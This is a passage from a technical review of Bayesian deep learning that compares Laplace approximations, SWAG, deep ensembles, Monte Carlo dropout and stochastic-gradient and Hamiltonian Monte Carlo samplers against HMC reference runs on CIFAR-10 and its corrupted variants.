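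On CIFAR-10 the method's negative log-likelihood was 0.70, compared with 0.84 for Riemannian Laplace, 1.93 for linearised Laplace and 2.29 for sampled Gauss-Newton Laplace. This comparison probably overstates the method's advantage. A model that gives all ten classes equal probability scores 2.30, so the sampled Laplace baseline was barely better than uniform guessing, and Immer and colleagues had reported 0.60 for linearised Laplace on the same dataset with a different network. Reichlin and colleagues acknowledge that their Laplace results are worse than those in other studies, and suggest that differences in network size and in how the MAP network was trained may be the cause. The method samples uniformly along each path instead of weighting points by their posterior probability, so it is not designed to compute the exact average.

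A different idea is to leave out the weight posterior altogether. The predictive probability of a label $y$ at a new input $x$ is a ratio of two marginal likelihoods:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\frac{p(D,y\mid x)}{p(D)}$$

In *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026) apply Laplace's method separately to the numerator and denominator of the posterior predictive. In effect, they add the model's own prediction to the training data, refit, and measure how much the likelihood, the prior density and the curvature change. This requires no sampling, but refitting for every prediction takes a lot of computation, so they also offer a faster version that keeps the original weights and updates only the likelihood and curvature terms.

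The tests so far cover only regression. In simple models with a known exact answer, both versions matched it almost perfectly for 20 to 100,000 data points. With a million, rounding errors made the shortcut unstable, but higher numerical precision fixed this. Both versions did less well on neural networks. On a simulated problem in which the noise varied with the input, the refitted version gave unstable calibration. The shortcut's wide intervals covered too few observations because the shortcut ignores how far the added point would have moved the weights. Standard Laplace gave intervals that were too wide.

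## How do SWAG, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo samplers approximate the same average?

Most methods other than the linearised Laplace approximation need a list of weight vectors to average over. They differ in how they obtain the list and in how much training that takes, from none to many thousands of passes through the data.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at every training step and is normally turned off at test time. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) proposed leaving it on, running the network several times with a fresh random mask each time, and averaging the results. Gal and Ghahramani showed in that paper that dropout training can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference, with each mask acting as a draw from an approximate posterior.

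Monte Carlo dropout avoids extra training only if the network was originally trained with dropout, so *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) does not count it as post-hoc. Many recent networks instead use stochastic depth, a regulariser that skips whole blocks of layers at random. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) extends the same Bayesian interpretation to stochastic depth.

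In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) point out that any sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data, which is a serious objection to the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. If the user fixes the dropout rate in advance, the spread of each weight relative to its size is the same after a hundred examples as after a million.

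### SWAG

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, introduced SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the path that training takes. Starting from trained weights, it continues stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a fairly high constant learning rate, so that the weights keep wandering instead of settling. At regular intervals it records a snapshot $w_t$. After $T$ snapshots, the mean and the variance of each weight are

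$$\bar w=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T w_t,\qquad \Sigma_{\text{diag}}=\mathrm{diag}\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T w_t^2-\bar w^2\Big)$$

To capture some correlations as well, SWAG keeps a matrix $\hat D$ with $K$ columns, each the difference between one of the last $K$ snapshots and the running mean at that point. A new network is then

$$\tilde w=\bar w+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}z_1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D z_2$$

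where $z_1$ and $z_2$ contain independent standard Gaussian numbers. Storage comes to $K+2$ weight vectors, and drawing a sample is cheap. Networks with batch normalisation also need a pass over some training data for every sample, to recompute the normalisation statistics.

The factors of $\sqrt2$ are there because the diagonal and low-rank parts both contain the variance of each weight. As a side effect, they halve the correlations between weights. Suppose two weights, each with variance 1, always move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their sum never changes. The variance of the sum across the snapshots is then 0, but SWAG gives 1 and a purely diagonal Gaussian gives 2.

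Why should the path of SGD say anything about the posterior? Take one weight with posterior precision $A$, and let $V$ be the variance of the mini-batch gradient, scaled up to estimate the gradient of the whole loss. Each step of size $\alpha$ pulls the weight towards the minimum and also kicks it at random. The two effects balance when the variance of the weight is about

$$\frac{\alpha V}{2A}$$

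The learning rate sets the variance of the Gaussian, which equals the posterior variance $1/A$ only if $\alpha=2/V$. A network has many directions with different values of $V$, so a single learning rate may not suit them all. In practice people tune it. Jordahn and colleagues, for example, choose the learning rate that gives the best log predictive density on validation data, much as users of Laplace choose the prior precision.

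Maddox and colleagues found that the assumptions behind an earlier theory equating SGD with posterior sampling do not hold for deep networks. They support SWAG with empirical evidence instead. In a 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, they measured the loss along the main directions of the SWAG covariance and found that the loss valley was wider in the directions with more variance.

These directions are a tiny fraction of weight space, however, and Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance along a random direction. SWAG differs greatly from Laplace here, because Laplace keeps the full prior variance in directions that the data do not constrain. SGD gets no mini-batch noise along those directions and hardly moves, so SWAG gives them only the variance that its diagonal part adds. This small variance probably explains why SWAG can sample from the original nonlinear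 network without the collapse in accuracy that Immer and colleagues saw with Laplace. But it also means that SWAG leaves out much of the uncertainty that the data do not resolve.

SWAG is post-hoc in a weaker sense than Laplace. On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues downloaded trained networks and ran ten more epochs, recording four snapshots per epoch. On the CIFAR datasets they collected snapshots from epoch 160 of a 300-epoch run, so there the method was part of training. Both approaches require the training data and a training set-up. SWAG also centres the Gaussian on the averaged weights $\bar w$ instead of the original weights, and the single network at $\bar w$ often predicts better than the original. Measuring the Gaussian's contribution therefore requires comparing SWAG with the network at $\bar w$.

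### Deep ensembles

To build a deep ensemble, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues initialise $M$ networks at random, train each separately on the full dataset in a different random order, and average their predicted probabilities with equal weight. They recommend $M=5$. They found that random starting weights and shuffling made the networks differ enough, and that the older method of training each network on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, made results worse.

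If the training loss includes weight decay, each member is a MAP network, and the ensemble corresponds to the approximate posterior

$$q(w)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\delta(w-\hat w_m)$$

where $\delta$ puts all its probability on one point. Unlike Laplace and SWAG, an ensemble covers several modes but ignores the surroundings of each.

### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offered ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian networks. Their best argument is that an ensemble can help even when no single setting of the weights is correct, because the combined predictor may be better than any of its members. Bayesian model averaging assumes that one setting is correct and averages only because there is not yet enough data to identify it.

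Wilson and Izmailov accept this distinction but deny that it makes deep ensembles non-Bayesian. The members share one architecture and one training objective, so as data accumulate they should converge on the same hypothesis, just as the posterior does. With realistic amounts of data, many different solutions fit about equally well, so neither is likely to converge. More importantly, they argue, networks tend to make similar predictions only when they come from the same mode, so a few networks from different modes can approximate the integral better than many samples from one.

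They tested this on a one-dimensional regression problem, with 200 HMC chains as the reference. The ensemble's predictions came closer to the reference as the ensemble grew, up to 50 members. They also tested a variational method, which fits a Gaussian with independent weights to the posterior by optimisation. Its predictions stayed about equally far from the reference regardless of the number of samples. This supports the claim about modes, but an independent Gaussian is a weak baseline, and the problem was very small.

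*Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) argues that deep ensembles are not guaranteed to sample from the Bayesian posterior.

Suppose the posterior has two modes, one holding 90% of the probability and the other 10%. Networks from the first give a certain class a probability of 0.9, and networks from the second give it 0.2, so the exact average is 0.83. If random starting weights lead to each mode equally often, the average of a deep ensemble approaches 0.55, not 0.83, as members are added. How often training reaches a mode depends on the distribution of starting weights and the optimiser, and it need not equal the mode's posterior probability.

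In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (2023), Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues treat both deep ensembles and variational Bayesian methods as ways of optimising over probability distributions instead of single weight vectors. They use this framework to design ensembles whose members interact during training, and prove that these converge to a well-defined optimum. The proof applies only to these modified ensembles, not to standard deep ensembles.

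Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, argue that ordinary ensembles already perform exact Bayesian averaging under a prior learned from the data, a mixture of point masses. This follows because, when any prior is allowed, the one that makes the training labels most probable puts all its probability on the weights that fit them best. But a prior that rules out everything except a few trained networks does not represent what anyone believed before seeing the data. The result describes ensembles in Bayesian terms but does not bring them any closer to the average under an ordinary Gaussian prior, which is what fidelity means here. Wilson and Izmailov better explain why ensembles can come close to that average, though their critics are right that adding members does not guarantee convergence to it.

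### Adding noise to SGD

What would turn a training run into a sampler? In 2011, Welling and Teh, in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, gave a simple answer, which is to add noise of the right size. With $\tilde L$ for the mini-batch estimate of the loss $L$, the update of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is

$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\alpha_k\nabla\tilde L(w_k)+\sqrt{2\alpha_k}\,\epsilon_k$$

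where $\epsilon_k$ is standard Gaussian noise. For a dataset of $N$ examples and a mini-batch $S$, the gradient is

$$\nabla\tilde L(w)=-\frac{N}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)-\nabla\log p(w)$$

As *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) notes, removing the noise term leaves ordinary SGD on the MAP objective.

The mini-batch gradient is itself noisy, so the sampler receives more noise than the formula intends. In the one-weight case, the variance settles at

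$$\frac{2+\alpha V}{A(2-\alpha A)}$$

The 2 in the numerator comes from the added noise and $\alpha V$ from the mini-batches. Plain SGD has only the second term. Take the earlier example with a posterior precision of 5, hence a true variance of 0.2, and let the mini-batch gradient have a variance of 200:

| Step size | Variance under SGD | Variance under SGLD | Steps to forget the start, roughly |
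|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.205 | 0.410 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.221 | 200 |
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.202 | 2,000 |

At the largest step size, SGD happens to have about the right spread, while SGLD has twice the correct spread. As the step size shrinks, SGD converges to a single point and SGLD approaches the posterior, but each tenfold reduction makes the chain ten times slower. In theory, the step sizes should have an infinite sum, so that the chain can travel any distance, and their squares should have a finite sum, so that the errors vanish. Real runs stop long before that limit and retain some bias.

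Running several SGLD chains in parallel amounts to training a deep ensemble with added noise. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) observes that this noise becomes very small relative to the gradient steps when there is much data, and concludes that plain ensembles already approximate the posterior with a small bias. That conclusion seems too optimistic for large networks. In directions that the data leave free, only weight decay opposes the noise, and it also weakens relative to the data as the dataset grows. The variance in those directions therefore still grows to the prior variance $1/\lambda$, however large the dataset, whereas a plain ensemble member has no such spread around its mode. With 50,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005 on the mean loss, this growth takes on the order of 20,000 steps, or about 50 epochs with batches of 128.

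### Momentum, friction and cyclical steps

SGLD moves in a random walk, which is a slow way to cross a long valley. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), which Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, introduced, adds a momentum vector $r$:

$$r\leftarrow(1-c)\,r-\alpha\nabla\tilde L(w)+\sqrt{2\alpha(c-\hat b)}\;\epsilon,\qquad w\leftarrow w+r$$

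This update is SGD with momentum plus noise. The friction $c$ removes energy at each step and the noise puts energy back. Since mini-batches already supply some of the noise, the update subtracts an estimate of their contribution, $\hat b$. With $c=1$ and $\hat b=0$, the update reduces to SGLD.

If $\hat b$ were exact, friction and noise would balance, and the continuous-time version would have the posterior as its stationary distribution. In a real network, the mini-batch noise varies with the parameters and its full covariance is unknown. As *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) explains, a wrong estimate upsets the balance and biases the samples. Many users set $\hat b$ to zero and rely on small step sizes.

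In simulations by Chen and colleagues, SGHMC, which uses momentum, estimated the covariance of a two-dimensional Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9 more accurately than SGLD, and its samples were less correlated. On a film-rating task the two methods were nearly equal, with prediction errors of 0.8411 and 0.8412, compared with 0.8538 for SGD.

Neither sampler easily leaves the mode it starts in, because the small steps needed for accuracy are too small to cross a barrier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, divide a run of $n$ steps into $C$ cycles and restart the step size in each:

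$$\alpha_k=\frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left[\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{mod}(k-1,\lceil n/C\rceil)}{\lceil n/C\rceil}\right)+1\right]$$

Cyclical SGLD begins each cycle by running plain SGD with large steps, which moves it to a new region. Later in the cycle, it adds noise and collects samples while the steps shrink towards zero. On a mixture of 25 Gaussians in two dimensions, ordinary SGLD stayed in the modes near its starting points, while the cyclical version found many more.

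Zhang and colleagues prove that the bias of an average over the samples is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_0 n}+\alpha_0$$

A longer run shrinks the first term but not the second. The proof also omits the noiseless SGD phase, which determines the modes. The method may therefore reach several modes without visiting them in proportion to their probability, and much the same objection applies to deep ensembles.

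### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

HMC treats the weights as the position of a puck sliding without friction over a surface whose height is the loss. One iteration goes as follows.

1. Draw a random momentum $r$ from a standard Gaussian, which gives the puck a push.
2. Simulate the slide in many small steps. Each step changes the momentum by the gradient of the loss over the full dataset and then moves the weights along the momentum.
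3. Compute the total energy, $H=L(w)+\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$, before and after the slide.
4. Accept the new weights with probability $\min\big(1,\,e^{H_{\text{old}}-H_{\text{new}}}\big)$. After a rejection, count the old weights as another sample.

A perfect simulation would conserve energy, and HMC would accept every proposal. Simulating in finite steps introduces errors, which the final accept-reject step corrects exactly. If the energy has risen by 0.1, HMC accepts the proposal with probability 0.90; if it has risen by 5, with probability 0.007. Because of this correction, HMC has no bias from its step size once it has run long enough, but a run of practical length may not visit every mode.

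Using mini-batch gradients in the second step reduces computation. But Chen and colleagues proved that, without friction, the gradient noise keeps spreading the distribution out, and the posterior is no longer stationary. An accept-reject step could correct this, but computing the energy requires a pass over the whole dataset, which cancels the reduction in computation. Doing it rarely doesn't help much, because a long noisy trajectory ends far from its starting energy and is usually rejected. SGLD and SGHMC therefore omit the accept-reject step and accept a bias that depends on the step size.

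Even with full gradients, sampling takes a lot of computation in large networks. The error in the energy grows with the number of weights, so the sampler must take smaller steps to keep its acceptance rate from falling, and it moves more slowly.

### Samplers that start from trained networks

*Position* (2026) argues for a return to sampling in Bayesian deep learning. It names two historical obstacles: chains that get stuck in regions of low probability, and the need for full-batch gradients. Starting each chain from a trained network deals with the first obstacle.

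Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, train a deep ensemble and then run a sampler from each member. Their sampler differs from HMC in that the puck always moves at the same speed, and the gradient only turns it. With $u$ for the direction of travel and $d$ for the number of weights, the motion follows

$$dw=u\,dt,\qquad du=(I-uu^\top)\Big(-\frac{\nabla L(w)}{d-1}\,dt+\eta\,dW\Big)$$

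where $dW$ is random noise and the factor $I-uu^\top$ keeps the length of $u$ at 1. In continuous time the posterior is stationary for any noise level $\eta$, even zero. The method uses full-batch gradients and no accept-reject step; it controls the bias by shrinking the step size until energy errors are small. Each chain takes 50,000 steps to warm up and 10,000 to sample, of which it keeps 1,000 or 100.

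The main comparison was with an ensemble of chains that also started from trained networks but used the No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of HMC that sets its own trajectory lengths. On six small regression datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 16 units, the new method had the higher log predictive density each time, with about a ninth as many gradient evaluations. On bicycle rentals, for example, it scored 0.645 against 0.625, while the plain ensemble scored 0.390. Greater fidelity to the posterior probably doesn't explain the new method's advantage, because its sampler has an uncorrected bias and the No-U-Turn Sampler is corrected. The No-U-Turn Sampler was nearly always close to its cap on trajectory length, so its chains may not have explored enough. The scores also measure prediction rather than fidelity to the posterior.

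Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) address the second obstacle in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* If the noise level does not matter, mini-batches might already supply the noise the sampler needs. Sommer and colleagues prove that this works in continuous time if the noise is equally strong in all directions, but that unequal noise biases the samples. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian, the squared bias of the simple version rose from 0.003 with equal noise to 0.245 with unequal noise, worse than SGLD's 0.184. Rescaling each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise reduced the squared bias to 0.038.

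On three regression datasets, with equal numbers of passes through the data, the rescaled sampler clearly beat SGHMC. The paper describes the gap to the full-batch sampler as entirely closed, which is fair for two of the datasets. On the third, which covers building energy use, the rescaled sampler's log predictive density was 2.02, against 2.20 for the full-batch sampler.

Larger networks needed a further safeguard, which adapts the step size and cancels any step whose energy error is unusually large. It prevents chains from flying off but does not restore exactness as HMC's accept-reject step does. With it, the full method, pSMILE, ran on a network with 11 million weights for CIFAR-10 and one with 22 million for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

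| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 log predictive density | Imagenette accuracy | Imagenette log predictive density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 89.95% | −0.303 | 76.88% | −0.986 |
| SGHMC | 91.04% | −0.291 | 75.78% | −0.784 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 91.40% | −0.258 | 76.38% | −0.782 |
| pSMILE | 91.35% | −0.260 | 77.32% | −0.771 |

On CIFAR-10, the new sampler, pSMILE, performs about as well as cyclical SGLD, a method seven years older. Its clearer advantage is its tolerance of a badly chosen step size. In a small language model, SGHMC deteriorated sharply when the initial step size was wrong, while pSMILE improved on the ensemble at step sizes spanning four orders of magnitude. All three samplers had a better log predictive density than the plain ensemble, but they also took extra gradient steps and averaged more networks. The table omits SWAG, so it doesn't show how much of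 the gain a Gaussian approximation could have captured.

### Do these samplers narrow the gap?

A Monte Carlo chain that starts from one trained network is post-hoc in the same sense as SWAG, because both continue from existing weights with more gradient steps. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights along its path, whereas the sampler uses the visited weights themselves, so its samples can follow a curved region of low loss. Around a single mode, the methods therefore differ in compute only by degree, according to how many steps each one runs.

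The 2025 method still does not weight modes by their posterior probability. Given unlimited time, a chain would visit each mode in proportion to its posterior probability, regardless of where it started. The 2025 method deliberately keeps the chains short and relies on the ensemble to find the modes. It then gives every chain equal weight, so in the two-mode example above it would still mix the modes half and half. *From Global to Local* (2025) concludes that researchers should test samplers on how well they explore the neighbourhood of a minimum, since theory does not guarantee that they cover the whole posterior of a neural network. In its benchmark, stochastic-gradient samplers recovered information about that neighbourhood.

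The 2025 paper reports single chains separately, and how much one mode can achieve depends on the network. On Fashion-MNIST, with a convolutional network of 61,706 weights, the average single network had a log predictive density of −0.361. One chain raised this to −0.225, about the same as the whole deep ensemble (−0.227), and chains from all the ensemble members reached −0.216. With a smaller network of 7,452 weights, one chain raised the density only from −0.725 to −0.684, while the ensemble reached −0.486 and the full set of chains reached −0.430.

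## How close do the approximations come to exact Bayesian predictions, and does closeness help

In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on a modern image classifier to approximate the exact Bayesian model average as closely as they could. The run took far more computation than anyone would use in practice. They released the samples, which other researchers have since used to test methods that need less computation.

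### The reference run

The network was a ResNet-20, a convolutional network with 20 layers, and the training data were 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. Every weight had a Gaussian prior with a variance of 1/5. Izmailov and colleagues trained all the competing methods on the same images, without data augmentation.

In HMC, each simulated trajectory should be long enough to make the new sample nearly independent of the old one. On a Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$, the trajectory oscillates with period $2\pi\alpha$. After a quarter of a period, the position depends only on the random momentum drawn at the start, so the ideal length is $\pi\alpha/2$. Izmailov and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the standard deviation of the prior, reasoning that the prior determines the scale of most weights in a large network. In their samples, most weights did vary about as much under the posterior as under the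 prior.

With $\alpha=\sqrt{1/5}$ and a step size of $10^{-5}$, each sample takes 70,248 steps, each requiring a full pass through the training data. Each of the three chains produced 290 samples, of which the first 50 were discarded and the other 240 kept. This took $3\times 290\times 70{,}248$, or about 61 million, epochs. One sample took roughly an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. By comparison, a deep ensemble of 50 networks took 25,000 epochs.

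### How close the cheaper methods came

The table shows how often each method picks the same top class as HMC (agreement) and how far its probabilities are from HMC's (total variation). It covers the ordinary test images and CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 16 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities. Mean-field variational inference uses optimisation to fit a Gaussian in which the weights are independent. The HMC row compares one chain with the average of the other two.

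| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
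| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% | 0.194 |

On clean images, a single network's predictions differ from HMC's by 0.190 in total variation, while separate HMC runs differ from each other by 0.074. Mean-field variational inference closes 47% of the gap between those figures, the deep ensemble 65%, SGLD 69% and cyclical SGHMC 78%. Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble beat SGLD in total variation, but their figures show SGLD slightly closer to HMC. Their broader conclusion still holds that a deep ensemble, often regarded as non-Bayesian, came closer to the Bayesian average than mean-field variational inference, a standard Bayesian method.

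None of the methods came very close to HMC's predictions. Even cyclical SGHMC predicted a different class on 7% of clean images and 19% of corrupted ones. The comparison did not include the Laplace approximation or SWAG.

### SWAG and Laplace against the same samples

Seligmann and colleagues filled that gap in 2023, again with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They tested last-layer Laplace, with a diagonal covariance and a prior precision tuned after training, as well as SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout and several variational methods. One of the variational methods, rank-1 variational inference, learns a distribution over a small set of multipliers for each layer's weights.

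The mean confidence in the table follows from their other figures, because the signed calibration error equals accuracy minus mean confidence.

| Method | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Agreement | Total variation | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 90.3% | 83.5% | 100% | 0 | 0.320 |
| MAP network | 92.5% | 97.0% | 90.6% | 0.172 | 0.296 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 92.4% | 96.4% | 90.6% | 0.169 | 0.282 |
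| Mean-field variational inference | 89.8% | 94.4% | 90.0% | 0.161 | 0.387 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 94.1% | 92.3% | 0.144 | 0.174 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 0.132 | 0.216 |
| SWAG | 92.1% | 87.9% | 91.0% | 0.130 | 0.250 |
| Rank-1 variational inference | 88.1% | 84.0% | 91.0% | 0.116 | 0.363 |

Seligmann and colleagues concluded from the total variation figures that modern single-mode methods approximate the posterior better than deep ensembles do. This is consistent with the 2021 result. Both papers found that the ensemble is closer to HMC than mean-field variational inference is, but the newer paper also tested better single-mode methods.

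The ranking also depends on the measure. The deep ensemble is still ahead of SWAG, dropout and Laplace by agreement. The rankings probably differ because total variation is sensitive to a method's general level of confidence. HMC is underconfident on these images, with a mean confidence of 83.5% and an accuracy of 90.3%. Two classifiers' confidences on any single image cannot differ by more than their total variation. The ensemble's mean confidence is 10.6 points above HMC's, so its total variation from HMC must be at least 0.106, which is most of the 0.144 observed. For SWAG, the same bound is only 0.044.

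SWAG may therefore be closer to HMC than the ensemble is because it shares HMC's underconfidence, rather than because it identifies the images on which plausible networks disagree. Dividing the ensemble's logits by a temperature above 1 would probably bring it closer to HMC too, but would worsen its nearly perfect calibration.

A difference in training makes the distances harder to interpret. The MAP network of Seligmann and colleagues classified 92.5% of images correctly, compared with 83.4% for the single network in the 2021 study. Data augmentation is a likely cause, since it added six to nine points for the same architecture in one of the 2021 experiments. If so, part of each method's distance from HMC comes from the difference in training rather than from its approximation of the posterior. An ensemble that classifies 94.4% of images correctly must disagree on at least 4.1% of images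 with a reference that classifies 90.3% correctly, however good the ensemble's posterior is.

Last-layer Laplace brought the MAP network's predictions only slightly closer to HMC's, reducing total variation from 0.172 to 0.169. On the most severely corrupted images, total variation fell from 0.390 to 0.380, while SWAG and dropout both reached 0.277. Seligmann and colleagues sampled the weights instead of linearising the network. Sampling ruined the full-network Laplace predictions described earlier, but it doesn't cause that problem here because the logits are already linear in the last layer's weights. The method is more likely limited by keeping everything before the last layer fixed.

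A linearised Laplace approximation over all the weights might come closer to HMC in total variation by lowering confidence on images where this MAP network is more confident than HMC. But it seldom changes the predicted label, so its agreement with HMC would stay close to the MAP network's 90.6%.

### Has the reference converged?

To check whether their chains had run long enough, Izmailov and colleagues used the $\hat R$ statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. For three long chains it is approximately

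$$\hat R\approx 1+\frac43\cdot\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{within}}}$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the chain averages and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance of the samples inside a chain. On CIFAR-10, about 91% of the predicted probabilities had an $\hat R$ below 1.1. Most weights also had small values, but some had very large ones. The chains had therefore explored different parts of weight space while making similar predictions.

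A plot by Izmailov and colleagues supports the idea that one chain can find varied solutions. They took three samples from the same chain and plotted the posterior density on the plane through them. The samples appeared to lie in three separate modes. A chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated modes, so these must connect through other dimensions. Izmailov and colleagues therefore expect Laplace and variational methods to miss many good solutions.

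But an $\hat R$ below 1.1 is weaker evidence of convergence than it may seem. On images where HMC samples switch between probabilities near 0 and near 1, the standard deviation within a chain can be about 0.4. $\hat R$ then stays below 1.1 as long as the standard deviation of the chain averages is below 0.11, and averages that differ by this much can easily favour different classes.

Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, compared the chains directly. All three predicted the same class on 90% of the clean test images, but on under 60% for some corruptions. To check how much disagreement the limited number of samples could explain, they created artificial chains by resampling the first one. These agreed on more than 94% of images for every kind of data. The real chains also differed in accuracy by up to 8 percentage points on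 some corruptions, and one chain was worse than the other two on all of them. Sharma and colleagues conclude that each chain had missed part of the posterior, even after so much computation.

On clean images, the HMC reference is good enough to show that an ensemble is closer to the Bayesian average than a single network is. It is not good enough to show whether the ensemble or SGLD is closer, because their scores differ by 0.005, while separate HMC runs differ from each other by 0.074. Fidelity scores are even less reliable on corrupted images. HMC's low accuracy on those images is a firmer result, because its accuracy averaged over all corruptions had a standard deviation of 0.9 points across the three runs, while the gap to the ensemble was 6 points.

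### Does the exact average predict better?

When every method trained on the same unaugmented images, HMC had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also had the best of both on IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model labels as positive or negative. On five small regression datasets, HMC did at least as well as the alternatives except on the Boston housing data, where SWAG had a slightly lower average error but a much worse log-likelihood.

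The gains were smaller for out-of-distribution detection. Izmailov and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how well confidence separated CIFAR-10 test images from those of two other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.857 for HMC and 0.853 for the ensemble. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, it was 0.881 for HMC and 0.853 for the ensemble. A specialised detector based on distances between the network's features reached 0.882 on CIFAR-100 and 0.991 on SVHN.

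HMC's advantage also depends on training the other methods without random data augmentation, which the HMC run could not use. In the 2023 table, the ordinary MAP network beats HMC on both accuracy and log-likelihood, so the training recipe mattered more than the quality of the Bayesian model average.

Sharma and colleagues ran HMC on small regression networks and varied how many weights they treated as uncertain, starting with the largest and fixing the rest at their MAP values. On ordinary test sets, including more weights improved the predictions at first and then made no difference. On a range of inputs that had been removed from the training data, including more weights improved the predictions at first and then made them worse.

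The results for linearised Laplace were similar. On CIFAR-10, applying a Kronecker-factored posterior to only the input and output layers gave a slightly better likelihood than applying it to all layers, with 900 times fewer uncertain weights. These partial posteriors do not aim to reproduce the full Bayesian average, so their success is evidence that a predictor can be useful without reproducing it.

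Sharma and colleagues support this with a theorem that a network with $n$ random biases and otherwise fixed weights can represent almost any continuous distribution of an $n$-dimensional output given the input. The theorem shows that a few random numbers are enough to describe noisy labels, but it doesn't show that they are enough to describe the uncertainty that comes from limited data, which is the purpose of the posterior.

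### Why HMC fails on corrupted images

On corrupted images, HMC did no better than a single SGD network. In Seligmann and colleagues' results, its gap to the deep ensemble grew with the severity of the corruption. At the highest level, HMC classified 59% of images correctly, the MAP network 69% and the ensemble 73%. HMC's confidence still matched its accuracy fairly well, with a calibration error of 5.5%, compared with 21.7% for the MAP network and 7.5% for the ensemble.

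The first explanation from Izmailov and colleagues is that individual HMC samples fit the training data less well than SGD solutions do. The Gaussian approximation shows why. A sample is displaced from the MAP weights in every direction at once, and each displacement adds a little to the training loss. On average, the cross-entropy summed over the training set rises by

$$\frac12\sum_j\frac{h_j}{h_j+\lambda}$$

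which is half the number of directions that the data determine. If 40,960 images determine 20,000 directions, a typical sample has a training loss about 0.24 nats per image higher than the MAP network's. Averaging many samples more than makes up for this on clean images. On corrupted ones, the individual networks may be too poor for averaging to rescue them.

To test this, they trained a small network on MNIST and added noise to the test digits. At one noise level, the SGD network classified nearly 60% of digits correctly, compared with about 20% for a single HMC sample. HMC matched SGD after they sharpened the posterior by raising it to the power 1,000, which keeps the samples close to the best-fitting weights. Changing the width of the prior did not close the gap. They did not repeat the sharpening test on CIFAR-10.

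A follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov et al., 2021), proposes a more specific cause. Some pixels near the edge of MNIST images are black in every training example. Like the free weight in the earlier two-weight example, the weights attached to these pixels are zero in the MAP network but have the full spread of the prior under the exact posterior.

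This matters only when a test image has noise in those pixels. Suppose there are 100 of them, each weight has a prior variance of 1/5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. In a network drawn from the posterior, the noise shifts the input to each first-layer unit by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 4.5, while it has no effect in the MAP network. Photographs rarely have pixels that are always black, but neighbouring pixels are so alike that some combinations of them hardly vary until noise is added. The paper proposes priors with less variance along such combinations, which made its Bayesian networks more robust.

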